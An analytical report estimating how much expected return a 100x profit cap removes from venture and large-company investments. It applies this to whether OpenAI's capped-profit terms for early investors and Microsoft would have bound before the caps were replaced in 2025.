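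Horsley Bridge's record provides a check at 10x that doesn't require a fitted curve. Its deals above 10x received 4.5% of the dollars and produced 60% of the returns. If its funds doubled their money overall, those deals brought in $1.20 for every dollar the funds invested. With a 10x cap, they would have brought in $0.45. The cap would have removed $0.75 out of $2.00, or 37.5%, which is close to the formula's 39%. The share removed would be 30% if the funds returned 1.5x overall and 45% if they returned 3x.

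There is no equally direct figure for 100x, but Correlation's counts narrow the range. About 35% of its financings returned at least their cost, 4% at least 10x and about 0.45% at least 50x. These counts imply an a of 0.94 between 1x and 10x and about 1.36 between 10x and 50x. Carta's counts of Series A companies imply an a of 1.14 between 50x and 100x and about 1.35 between 100x and 500x, though only five companies had passed 500x.

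This bend explains much of the disagreement. Estimates of the tail exponent that include returns from 1x to 10x are near or below 1. Neumann, for example, derived a density exponent of 1.88 from Correlation's data, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.88. Estimates that use only the large wins are closer to 1.3, and these are the relevant ones for a 100x cap.

If 4% of financings return at least 10x, as Correlation found, and a is 1.35 above that point, then 0.18% return more than 100x. Those financings exceed 100x by an average of 286x. Spread over all financings, that excess equals about half the cost of the average investment. If the average investment returns two to three times its cost, between 17% and 26% of the expected return lies above 100x, which is the basis for the estimate of about a fifth.

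### How badly small samples measure the tail

The usual way to estimate a tail exponent is the Hill estimator, described in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024). It takes the largest k results in a sample, averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the smallest of them, and inverts that average. The estimate depends heavily on k, and a common rule is to use the top 1% to 5% of the sample. The method can be misleading when the tail is not close to a perfect power law, as seems to be the case here.

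The top 5% of 1,808 investments is 90 companies. The standard error of the estimated power-law exponent a is roughly a/√k, where k is the number of companies used, so an estimate of 1.3 from 90 companies has a 95% range of about 1.03 to 1.57. Across that range, the share of expected value above a 100x cap falls from 85% to 5%. Using all the winners, perhaps 900 companies, would narrow the range for that share to between 12% and 31%, but only by assuming that the same power law holds down to 1x.

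More elaborate tests also run short of data. At the highest multiples, Knicker and colleagues had too few observations to compare real portfolios with random ones.

The concentration of profits among investors can't settle the exponent either. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, found that 5% of venture capitalists generated 90% of investment profits. If winning investments follow a power law, the top 5% of them would hold about half of the winners' total value at a = 1.3 and 87% at a = 1.05. The 90% figure is closer to the second share but isn't directly comparable with either. Profits subtract losses, which makes the top group's share larger, and the figure is for venture capitalists, one of whom may have made a single investment and another fifty.

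An investor's own experience is an even poorer guide to how much return lies above a cap. If one deal in 250 reaches 100x, a portfolio of ten deals has about a 4% chance of containing one. Othman drew ten-deal portfolios at random from the AngelList investments, and about two thirds of them did worse than the average of the full set. A 100x cap would never affect the returns of most investors who accepted it, but a few would lose most of their gains to it.

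### Real returns have a ceiling

No company can be worth more than the whole economy, so no real investment has an infinite expected return. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) make this argument formally in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. Suppose a quantity has an upper limit H far above every observation so far. A power law fitted to those observations can have a tail exponent a below 1, and therefore an infinite average, although the true average must be finite. They give company size as an example, since a company's sales can't exceed GDP.

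Chen and Wang accept that the amount of money in the world is finite, but they defend models with an infinite average because these often fit the data better. They warn that cutting off the tail can give results that depend on where it is cut, or even mislead. They also discuss the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a coin is tossed until it lands tails and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. If the bank can pay no more than 2^20 dollars, about $1 million, the expected payoff is only $21, and doubling that limit adds $1.

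Venture returns behave similarly when a is close to 1. The table below gives the share of expected value above a 100x cap if no winner can return more than a fixed ceiling.

| Tail exponent a | Ceiling of 1,000x | Ceiling of 10,000x | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| 1.05 | 25% | 39% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 45% | all |
| 0.9 | 37% | 58% | all |

The objection is correct, and a ceiling on returns removes the infinities, but the cap is still costly to investors. With a ceiling of 1,000x and an a of 1.05, a quarter of the expected value lies above 100x. The choice of ceiling also matters most at low exponents, where it almost entirely determines the estimate.

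Farina and colleagues considered unbounded returns unrealistic and tried ceilings from 50x to 1,000x. These ceilings are too low for seed investments. They themselves report that Google's first angel investor made about 20,000x, and Othman puts Peter Thiel's return on an early stake in Facebook at 2,200x.

Their simulations apply a ceiling the way a profit cap does, by replacing any higher return drawn from the power law with the ceiling itself. With a ceiling of 50x on every investment, a fund's chance of doubling its money rose with the number of companies it held, up to about 40, and then fell. With a ceiling of 100x, the chance rose up to about 100 companies and then stayed level.

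The capped-average formula explains both results. Under the fitted return distribution, the average return per investment, including those that lose money, is about 1.7x with a 50x limit and 1.9x with a 100x limit. A large fund's return tends to be close to that average, so with a 50x limit, adding companies eventually makes a 2x return less likely.

Without a limit on returns, the same fit gives an average of about 7x per investment. Levine's calculation from actual financings was close to 2x, which is what the fit gives with a limit of around 100x. The fit still reproduces the observed counts fairly well, with 33% of investments returning at least 1x, 3% at least 10x and 0.5% at least 50x. The 5x difference comes from returns so large and rare that a sample of 21,000 financings might contain only a few of them, and the historical average can't show whether such returns are impossible or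 just absent so far.

The right ceiling depends on the price the investor paid. Suppose a company reaches $5 trillion and each investor keeps half of their original percentage. A seed investor who bought in at a $10 million valuation would make 250,000x, one who bought in at $5 billion would make 500x, and one who bought in at $50 billion would make 50x, which is below a 100x cap.

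## How often does an already large company multiply in value?

Large companies rarely grow even fivefold in a decade. Of the stocks that have ranked among both the largest and the most expensive in their markets, 7% went on to return five times their price over some ten-year period. Probably 1% to 3% of large companies grow tenfold in ten years. No company has grown 100-fold from a value of $1 trillion, so a 100x cap that can greatly reduce an early investor's profit may never affect someone who buys the same company late.

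### A century of listed stocks

In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder calculated the return on each of 29,754 US common stocks from 1926 to 2025, assuming an investor held the stock for as long as it traded in that period and reinvested the dividends. The median result was a loss of 6.9%. The average was a gain of more than 30,000%, about 300 times the stake, because a few stocks grew enormously.

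According to Morningstar's *Unconventional wisdom*, only 41% of the stocks beat one-month Treasury bills, short-term government debt that investors treat as almost riskless. Half of the stocks traded for less than seven years.

Bessembinder also measured the gains in dollars, counting only what shareholders earned beyond the return on Treasury bills. The net gain for the century was $91 trillion. About 59% of firms fell short of Treasury bills, by $10.7 trillion in all, and another 37% earned just enough to offset those losses. The remaining 1,082 firms, or 3.7%, account for the entire net gain, and 46 of them account for half of it. His earlier study of more than 64,000 stocks worldwide, described in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, similarly attributes all net wealth creation between 1991 and 2020 to 2.4% of firms.

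The largest multiples took a very long time. The 30 stocks with the highest total returns traded for 93.9 years on average, and their median return was 13% a year. The top stock, the tobacco company Altria, returned 16.5% a year for a hundred years, which turned $1 into $4.4 million. An investment takes 38 years to reach 100x at a steady 13% a year, and 48 years at the US market's 10.1%. A 100x cap with no time limit would therefore eventually limit the returns of an ordinary index fund.

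Fast growth seldom lasted. Powell, writing for the investment adviser Index Fund Advisors, notes that no stock appears on both Bessembinder's list of the highest total returns and his list of the highest annual returns.

Large companies can make their shareholders a great deal of money without a large multiple. From 2017 to 2025 the US market created $48 trillion of net wealth, more than in the previous 91 years, and 13 firms produced half of it. Morningstar's *15 US Stocks That Made Investors the Most Money* puts the gains of the top 15 stocks over the past decade at $27 trillion, and most of those companies were already among the largest when the decade began. A company that grows from $1.5 trillion to $5 trillion adds $3.5 trillion in value, but an investor who buys at the lower valuation ends up with about 3.3 times their money.

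Bessembinder leaves open whether artificial intelligence will concentrate gains further or spread them among more firms. Even if a few firms take a larger share of the gains, each would still have to grow from its present size.

### Fivefold and tenfold gains from a large start

In late 2025, when Tesla was worth about $1.5 trillion, its board approved a pay package for its chief executive that depends on the company reaching $8.5 trillion by 2035. *Tesla and the Trillion-Dollar Question* (2026), by the index company MSCI, examines how often large and mid-sized stocks grow fivefold in a decade. It uses more than a million ten-year return paths from the US and other developed markets, starting in 1974. Almost 30% of the paths made no gain, and fewer than 8% reached 5x.

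The analysts then sorted the stocks every month by market value and by price-to-earnings ratio, the share price divided by annual profit per share. Among stocks that were ever in the top tenth on both measures, 7% later made 5x over a ten-year period. That figure overstates a buyer's odds, because a stock that stayed in the group for years had many possible starting months and counted if it made 5x from any one of them. In the five years after first entering the group, these stocks trailed their regional market by 15 to 20 percentage points on average.

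A high price relative to profits, like large size, seems to lower later returns. For US large growth stocks, the starting price-to-earnings ratio explained about 70% of the variation in returns over the following decade, although MSCI adds that this relationship has weakened in the last fifteen years.

Stocks that join the ten largest in the US show the same slowdown. Those that joined between 1927 and 2024 had beaten the market by more than 25% a year over the previous three years, according to Dimensional's *Think Twice About Chasing the Biggest Stocks*. Five years after joining, they trailed it on average.

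Estimating the share of stocks that return more than 10x requires some extrapolation. A lognormal curve with 30% of ten-year returns below 1x and 8% above 5x puts about 1.3% above 10x. A power law starting at 5x with a tail exponent of 1.3, like AngelList's estimate for startups, gives about 3%. If the random growth in the lognormal model continued for another five years, about 5% of stocks would have passed 10x after fifteen years. These rates cover large and mid-sized companies together, so the odds are probably lower for a company already among the world's biggest.

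Large companies did much better in the latest decade. StatMuse's *best performing mega cap in last 10 years* gives returns of 11.8x for Microsoft and 8.8x for Apple over the ten years to January 2025. Both were already among the largest US companies in 2015. The list includes only companies that are very large now, so it leaves out the giants of 2015 that stagnated. MSCI calls the run of US megacaps since the financial crisis an outlier and says most of them started at moderate prices.

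Nvidia returned 248x over the same ten years. Under the lognormal model, the odds of such a return would be far less than one in a million, so the model clearly understates the probability of extreme returns. But Nvidia did not become a mega-cap until 2020, so its 2015 shareholders had room for growth that a buyer at $1.5 trillion doesn't have.

### Sales growth by starting size

A company's value can grow faster than its sales for a while, but a tenfold rise in value over ten years usually requires close to a tenfold rise in sales, or about 26% growth a year.

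In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) of the investment firm Morgan Stanley compared the forecasts of two AI businesses with the records of US public companies from 1950 to 2024. They grouped the public companies by starting sales, in 2024 dollars, and measured growth over the next five years.

| Starting sales | Five-year records | Average growth a year | Forecast for comparison | Companies that matched it |
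|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2–5 billion | 18,897 | 7.0% | OpenAI, 2024–2029: 108% a year | none |
| $8–12 billion | 4,385 | 5.7% | Oracle's cloud business, 2025–2030: 75% a year | none |
| $10–15 billion | almost 3,700 | – | OpenAI, 2025–2030: 72.7% a year | none |

OpenAI first forecast that its sales would grow from $3.7 billion to $145 billion. It later forecast growth from about $13 billion to $200 billion, and no company that started with $6.5 billion or more in sales has grown that fast for five years.

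Using a bell curve, Mauboussin and Callahan calculate that the first forecast lies about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. They also explain why this figure shouldn't be converted into a probability. On a bell curve, essentially no company would grow by 55–60% a year for five years, but in the records about one in a thousand did. Growth at that rate multiplies sales nine- or tenfold, so tenfold growth in five years is very rare but has happened.

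The estimates for growth rates that no company has achieved come from rules of thumb that turn zero cases into a small probability. One rule divides three by the number of records, and all the estimates are below 0.1%. But the 18,897 records come from only 2,229 companies, and a company's growth from 1990 to 1995 overlaps heavily with its growth from 1991 to 1996. Dividing three by the number of companies gives 0.13%, which is probably a fairer estimate of how high the probability could be, given this history.

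In a follow-up to questions about the forecasts, Morgan Stanley accepts that past results do not rule out OpenAI's growth. It counts fast adoption, high recent growth and the record of companies whose assets are mostly software and ideas in OpenAI's favour. But the years since 1950 included many other disruptive technologies, and most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there partly by buying other companies.

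Sales so far have exceeded the first forecast. Steady growth of 108% a year would give OpenAI about $16 billion in sales for 2026. By early that year its annualized sales had passed $25 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's had reached roughly $47 billion by May. These figures are good evidence that the base rates understated the labs' early growth. They are weaker evidence about future growth, because growth rates vary less among larger companies.

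### Entry price among startups

Among startups raising seed rounds, valuation has made surprisingly little difference to the multiple they later reached. Walker divided Carta's 2016–2020 seed companies into four equal groups by valuation, and about 6% of each group reached 50 times their seed valuation. However, 5.6% of the highest-valued group were worth $1 billion at some point, compared with 0.8% of the lowest-valued group.

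Companies that start at higher valuations reach $1 billion more often partly because they have less far to grow. A company that starts at $5 million has to grow 200-fold, while one that starts at $20 million has to grow only 50-fold. But the cheapest companies were slightly more likely to return 25x. Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data*, which summarises a talk by Walker, reports that 10.6% of them did so, against 8.8% of the most expensive.

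AngelList's records show a similar pattern. Othman ranked more than 6,000 first rounds from 2015 to 2021 by valuation within each year and split them into tenths. The most expensive tenth ranked fifth of the ten groups by share of deals that made 10x, and the cheapest ranked sixth. In *Do Startup Valuations Matter for Investment Returns?* (2023), Othman had already found no clear difference in returns across a roughly fivefold range of seed prices. His explanation is that founders with better prospects charge more for their shares, which offsets most of the advantage to investors.

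PitchBook reported the opposite, that the most expensive seed rounds do much better. Othman thinks this comes from how PitchBook collects data. It often adds a company's early rounds only after the company has become visible, so expensive rounds that led nowhere are more likely to be missing. That criticism is convincing, but AngelList's multiples are mostly paper returns, so neither dataset shows what investors will finally receive.

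All of this evidence comes from investments made at fairly low valuations. In the second quarters of 2017 to 2020, only the top 5% of seed rounds had valuations above $26–30 million. By the second quarter of 2026, that threshold had risen to $200.4 million, according to Walker's *Top Seed Valuations Hit Record Highs in Q2 2026*. A seed investor who buys in at a $200 million valuation and is later diluted by half needs a $40 billion company to make 100x. Better founders may justify some of the increase in valuations, but nobody has yet tested whether founders are better by the margin this would require.

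The best evidence on very large first rounds is thin. Bison Ventures, a venture firm, collected about 200 first rounds of $100 million or more from the past 15 years. Only 20% of the companies had recorded exits, and about 1% of the full set had returned 10x or more to the first investors. Crunchbase News published the analysis, and Pipeline Road's *Billion-Dollar Seeds Rarely Deliver Venture Returns, Data Shows* summarises it.

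That 1% isn't comparable with the 4% of all financings that reached 10x in Correlation's data, because about 160 of the 200 companies have no recorded exit. Two companies reached 10x, which is 5% of the roughly 40 with a recorded exit and no worse than the usual rate. The figures therefore can't show that large first rounds return 10x less often.

Individual cases suggest a lower ceiling on returns when a company is already large. Bison expected the first investors in OpenAI to make 30–40x at the valuations projected for its IPO. Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins each turned about $12.5 million in Google into around $4 billion, or 320x, and First Round Capital reportedly turned about $500,000 in Uber into $2.5 billion, or 5,000x. These are three of the most successful startups in history, so they illustrate the best case at different entry prices, not the typical one. The differences are still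 large enough to matter for a cap, since a 100x limit would have taken 98% of First Round's proceeds, more than two thirds of Sequoia's and none of the OpenAI investors' projected return.

### 100 times $1.5 trillion

Anthropic listed at roughly $1.5 trillion. For someone who bought at that price to make 100x, the company would have to be worth $150 trillion, even if it never issued another share. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and all the world's listed shares together were worth around $150 trillion at the start of 2026. In June 2026 only 16 listed companies were worth more than $1 trillion, according to Carson Group's *What Is a Trillion Dollars?*, and the largest, Nvidia, was worth a little under $5 trillion, about a thirtieth of the value required.

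World output is better compared with a company's annual profit than with its value, because output and profit are both yearly flows, while value is a stock. According to MSCI, US megacaps traded at about 32 times their annual earnings in early 2026. At that ratio, a $150 trillion company would need profits of $4.7 trillion a year, or about 4% of current world output. That is logically possible but far outside the historical record.

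A hundredfold gain is less extreme when spread over decades. At 13% a year, which is typical of Bessembinder's best stocks, a company worth $1.5 trillion would be worth $150 trillion after 38 years. If world output grew by 5% a year in dollar terms, it would exceed $750 trillion by then. A 100x cap could eventually limit a late investor's profit, but only after several decades of returns that very few companies have achieved.

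The table shows the company value at which a 100x cap starts to limit returns for investors who enter at different prices. The seed and Series D figures are the Carta medians given earlier, and $61.5 billion is the valuation at which Notable Capital invested in Anthropic.

| Entry valuation | Cap binds, no dilution | Cap binds, half of the stake kept |
|---|---|---|
| $24.3 million (median seed) | $2.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
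| $200.4 million (95th percentile seed, 2026) | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| $789 million (median Series D) | $79 billion | $158 billion |
| $61.5 billion (Anthropic, March 2025) | $6.2 trillion | $12.3 trillion |
| $1.5 trillion (Anthropic at listing) | $150 trillion | $300 trillion |

A single cap multiple therefore limits the seed investor but in practice does not limit the buyer at listing. Suppose both accept a 100x cap and the company reaches $5 trillion. The early investor from the first example, who put in $10 million and ended up with 5%, has a stake worth $250 billion but may keep only $1 billion, and the other $249 billion goes to the residual claimant. A late investor who put in $10 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation and was not diluted has a stake worth $33 billion and keeps all of it.

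This matters most for a company that raises most of its money late. Anthropic raised $91.6 billion in its IPO from investors whose returns a 100x cap would almost certainly never have limited.

For the cap to bind at the same company value for everyone, the multiple would have to fall in proportion as the entry valuation rises. A company could instead set multiples so that each investor's cap is equally likely to bind. About one early-stage investment in 250 returns 100x. Under the lognormal distribution fitted to MSCI's figures, one large stock in 250 exceeds a multiple of about 14x over ten years. A 14x cap on an investor in a large company would therefore be roughly as likely to bind as a 100x cap on an early investor. For a $1.5 trillion company, it would still take effect only at $21 trillion, more than four times Nvidia's value in June 2026. OpenAI set lower multiples for its later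 investors, although its first round was already far larger than an ordinary seed round.

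## When would OpenAI's caps have taken effect?

Microsoft's cap would have taken effect by October 2025, the month OpenAI abolished all its caps. The first investors' 100x cap would probably have taken effect a few months later, and the caps on people who invested in 2023 probably wouldn't have taken effect yet. The answer for Microsoft is fairly secure, but the one for the first investors is much less so, because published figures imply returns of anywhere from 30 to more than 500 times their investment.

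### The terms

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and created its profit-making subsidiary in March 2019. It said then that it would negotiate each investor's cap in advance. It called the 100x cap "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Employees' stakes were also capped. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts, so investors could not decide when to collect.

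Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later, outside the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the cap was now in single digits, apparently meaning the cap for new investors. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not announce this change.

The dollar amounts of the caps became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million, and sued over its change from a charity into a business. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict left open whether the change was proper, but the trial evidence is the best public record of the caps.

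The documents give each holder a "target redemption amount", the total it could receive. *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* (The Next Web) reports the figure for Michigan's endowment, and *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports the others.

| Holder | Contribution | Most it could receive | Multiple |
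|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan (first round) | $20 million | $2 billion | 100x |
| Microsoft | $13 billion | $92 billion | 7.1x |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | intellectual property valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100x |
| All holders together | – | $275 billion | – |

The same exhibit lists Khosla Ventures and the foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at $50 million each, a fund of the startup investor Y Combinator at $10 million, and the trust of Gmail creator Paul Buchheit at $3 million. With Michigan, the total is $133 million. If all five had the 100x cap, together they could receive at most $13.3 billion, or about 5% of the $275 billion.

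Unlike the capped share described at the start of this report, each of these claims was for a fixed number of dollars and had a set place in the order of payment. Michigan and the other early investors came before Microsoft, according to Particle's *Court Filing Shows Michigan’s Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet*. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* describes a similar order, with the earliest investors and employees first, Microsoft next and any surplus going to the nonprofit. Hays (2024) had reported in *OpenAI’s $100 billion mega deal doesn’t make a lot of sense* that Microsoft came first and would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. These accounts may describe different stages of the payout, but the court filing is the stronger evidence. The residual claim comes last in every version.

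David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, objected that the nonprofit had only 2.2% of the $275 billion while Microsoft had 15 times as much. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered that Microsoft's return could have been zero or negative and that the company had spent a great deal beyond the $13 billion. Schizer's percentage is correct but applies only to the first $275 billion. If OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion on these terms, before any increase in the caps, the nonprofit would have received about $731 billion.

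### A cap that rises by 20% a year

Schizer's other objection, to the yearly increase, has more force. In January 2023 Microsoft's president sent its board a memo projecting the $92 billion return. According to GeekWire, a footnote added 20% a year from 2025, and Luciano-Adams reports that the amount also rose with inflation. The increases would have continued until Microsoft had received everything it was due. Four 20% increases would have raised Microsoft's ceiling to $191 billion, and the extra money would have come out of the nonprofit's residual claim.

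It is unclear whether the first round's caps rose in the same way. The Economist's report was about the 100x cap, and Schizer spoke of increases for investors in general, but the published account of Michigan's claim gives a flat $2 billion. If the 100x cap did rise, then

cap after n increases = 100 × 1.2^n

which is 249x after five increases and 619x after ten.

An investment that is below this cap and grows by less than 20% a year never reaches it. Suppose a stake is worth 50 times its cost when the cap is 100x, and it then grows by 15% a year. After ten years it is worth 202 times its cost, but the cap has risen to 619x, so the stake has gone from half the cap to about a third of it.

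A cap that already limits an investor's return can later stop doing so. Suppose a stake is worth 180 times its cost and the cap is 144x. If the company then grows by 10% a year while the cap rises by 20%, the cap will exceed the value of the stake in the third year. To keep pace with the cap, OpenAI would have to multiply in value more than sixfold in ten years, which few large companies have done.

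Some increase is justified to compensate investors who wait a long time for their money, but 20% a year is more than enough, since it is double the long-run return on US stocks.

### Microsoft at the latest price

OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026: *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Whether a cap would bind at that price depends on what percentage of the company each investor would have owned without a cap. Nobody can observe that percentage, because the investors never held ordinary shares while the caps existed. The closest substitute is the stock they received in October 2025, when OpenAI exchanged the capped claims for shares. That stake may be smaller than an uncapped one would have been. Nadella suggested at the trial that Microsoft could have expected a larger holding in an ordinary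 company.

Microsoft received roughly 27% of OpenAI, worth about $135 billion at a $500 billion valuation. That was 10.4 times its $13 billion investment. Its cap would have been $110 billion after one increase, so the paper value of its stake was already above the cap.

Microsoft's percentage has fallen since, because OpenAI has sold new shares. Funding rounds just before the exchange had already diluted Microsoft, which would otherwise have held 32.5%, according to the joint statement quoted by Sherwood News. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, selling about 14% of the company. If Microsoft bought nothing in that round or in November, it now holds just under 23%, before counting any new stock for employees.

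At an OpenAI valuation of $1.25 trillion, Microsoft's stake is worth about $287 billion, or 22 times what it invested. Two increases would have raised the cap on Microsoft's return to $132 billion, or 10.2 times its investment. The cap would limit that return unless OpenAI's value fell below about $580 billion.

Other published figures for Microsoft differ slightly. Particle's *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain* describes a spreadsheet that gives Microsoft 26.79%, or $228 billion, at the March valuation. The spreadsheet is a reconstruction and seems to apply a percentage from before the March round to the valuation after it. Trial testimony about the nonprofit's stock supports that reading. The nonprofit held 26% in October 2025, which without dilution would be worth $222 billion at the $852 billion valuation. OpenAI's representatives put it at nearly $200 billion, close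 to the $190 billion that remains after dilution.

### The first round

Vinod Khosla has said that his firm invested its $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's valuation has since risen 1,250-fold. At the current valuation, the 100x cap would take effect if the first investors had kept at least 8% of their original ownership share, or 11.5% if the cap had risen twice, to 144x. Anthropic's 2023 investors kept about a quarter of theirs over three years. If OpenAI's first investors had done the same, they would now have about 312 times their money.

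The published estimates differ widely. Pipeline Road gives 30–40x at the valuations projected for an IPO. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), a web page about the reconstructed spreadsheet, estimates 30x for Khosla Ventures at $852 billion, which would be about 44x at today's price. The two estimates may not be independent, since 30x at $852 billion equals 35x at $1 trillion, which is within Pipeline Road's range.

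The blogger John Gruber (2026) gives much higher figures. He reports, from one anonymous source, that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, worth more than $5 billion in May. If that whole stake came from the $10 million in the court exhibit, Y Combinator had made over 500 times its money by then. But it may also hold shares from other dealings with OpenAI. One of its offshoots provided OpenAI's early funding in 2016, when Altman was running Y Combinator.

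Press reports that Michigan's stake is worth $2 billion don't settle the matter either. *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (Richmond, 2026) presents this as a return of 9,900%, but $2 billion is the ceiling from the court exhibit. Since October 2025, Michigan's return has depended on how many shares it received.

The October 2025 exchange helps test the estimates. OpenAI's share price rose about 46% between the exchange and the March round, so an investor with 30x in March had about 20x in October. At that multiple, Michigan would have received about $410 million of stock for a claim of up to $2 billion that ranked ahead of Microsoft's. Microsoft received $135 billion for a claim that had been worth at most $92 billion before the increases. Michigan would have had to accept very poor terms, so 30–40x is probably too low. Y Combinator's 0.6% is probably too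 high, because it implies that the fund received about $3.5 billion of stock for a claim capped at $1 billion.

What everyone else received gives a rough estimate of the first round's actual return. The dilution of Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to 27% implies that holders from before the latest funding rounds owned 83% of the company in October 2025, worth $415 billion. Microsoft and the nonprofit had $265 billion of that. The other $150 billion went to employees and earlier investors, whose claims had a combined ceiling of $177 billion in 2023. On average, they received about 85 cents of stock per dollar of that ceiling.

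If the first investors did about as well as that group, they had about 85x in October 2025. The share price has since risen about 2.1-fold, so they would have had 124x in March 2026 and 180x in November. If they did as well as Microsoft, relative to the 2023 ceilings, they would have about 310x. The group's average is an uncertain guide to the first investors' return. Any stakes that OpenAI granted to employees after 2023 count in the $150 billion but not in the $177 billion, which pushes the average up, but the first investors' place at the front of the queue should have earned them better terms than most.

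On the lower of these estimates, a fixed 100x cap would have started to bind between October 2025 and March 2026, less than six months after OpenAI removed it. A cap that had risen to 144x would have started to bind between March and November 2026.

### Investors from 2023

The return on money invested in 2023 is harder to determine. At the March valuation, the leaked table lists a return of 4.8x on about $3.5 billion for Thrive Capital, which it describes as a 2023 investor, and 2.7x on about $2.5 billion for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Those multiples become 7.0x and 3.9x at $1.25 trillion. According to Hays, Thrive was also preparing to invest $1 billion in 2024, so its 4.8x probably mixes cheap early shares with more expensive later ones. Money invested only in 2023 would have earned a higher return.

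The source is also weak. It lists a 140x return for Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel on an investment in 2015, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to sell. It lists a return of about 2x for SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, while the version Particle describes implies about 1.5x.

The caps for these investors are not public. If they had Microsoft's 7.1x cap, Thrive's return would be almost exactly at the cap, but two increases would have raised the cap above Thrive's current return.

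| Investor | Estimated multiple at $1.25 trillion | Cap before increases | Cap after two increases | Would the cap bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | about 180x (published figures imply 44x to over 700x) | 100x | 144x | probably |
| Microsoft | 22x | 7.1x | 10.2x | yes |
| Thrive Capital | 7x | unknown; 7.1x if like Microsoft's | 10.2x | probably not |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 3.9x | unknown; 7.1x if like Microsoft's | 10.2x | no |

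All of these caps would bind only on paper. No investor had received payments up to the limit before October 2025, so in the strictest sense no OpenAI cap has ever taken effect. To reach a cap in cash, the company would have had to pay out billions of dollars while spending more than it earned.

### What replaced the caps

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same kind of ordinary stock. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and the remaining 47% went to other investors and current and former employees. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors.

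Altman explained the change in May 2025, writing that capped profits made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, but not when many companies would build it. If competition keeps each company's profits modest, the caps would rarely take effect, so the nonprofit would lose little by giving them up and investors would gain little from their removal. Yet some investors had already made removing the caps a condition of their funding.

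According to GeekWire, The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI's total revenue-share payments to Microsoft are now limited to $38 billion. The limit applies to a commercial contract, and Microsoft's shares remain uncapped.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which requires average growth of 16.6% a year. The payoff increases from zero as the price rises above that level.

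If the starting point is the October 2025 price, the shares have already made part of the tenfold gain and need to rise about 4.7-fold in the remaining fourteen years, or 11.8% a year. OpenAI would then be worth at least $5.9 trillion, and more if it issued new shares. Under the lognormal distribution fitted to MSCI's figures, the chance of a tenfold gain in fifteen years was about 5% at the start, and the chance of the remaining 4.7-fold gain is about one in six. The actual chance is probably higher, because a young company's value is more volatile than that of a typical large stock.

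OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers, so its value can only be worked out for an assumed number. The estimates here assume a tenth as many shares as the company had in October 2025 and use the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price such rights, with an interest rate of 4.5%. On these assumptions, the warrant was worth about $2.5 billion at the start if OpenAI's shares were as volatile as MSCI's large stocks (about 26% a year), and $11 billion at a volatility of 40%. At the November 2026 price, the range is $14 billion to $35 billion. A warrant on a fifth as many shares would be worth twice as much.

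### Was it a fair exchange?

The Foundation gave up the right to everything above the caps. OpenAI defends the exchange on the grounds of certainty and timing. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, it would have received very little until the company had paid everyone else in full. The company also says that independent financial advisers helped the board and the attorneys general of California and Delaware took part in nearly a year of talks.

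A simple calculation supports OpenAI's view. Suppose a buyer had paid $500 billion for the company in October 2025, on the old terms and after one increase in all the caps. Holders of the 2023 claims, other than the nonprofit, would have received $323 billion. Later investors had put in at least $47 billion, counting the late 2024 round and $40 billion from SoftBank. If they had only got their money back, the nonprofit would have received $130 billion, the same as the value of the stock it was actually given. If they had doubled their money, the nonprofit would have received $84 billion. It was also given a warrant, so by this measure it did well.

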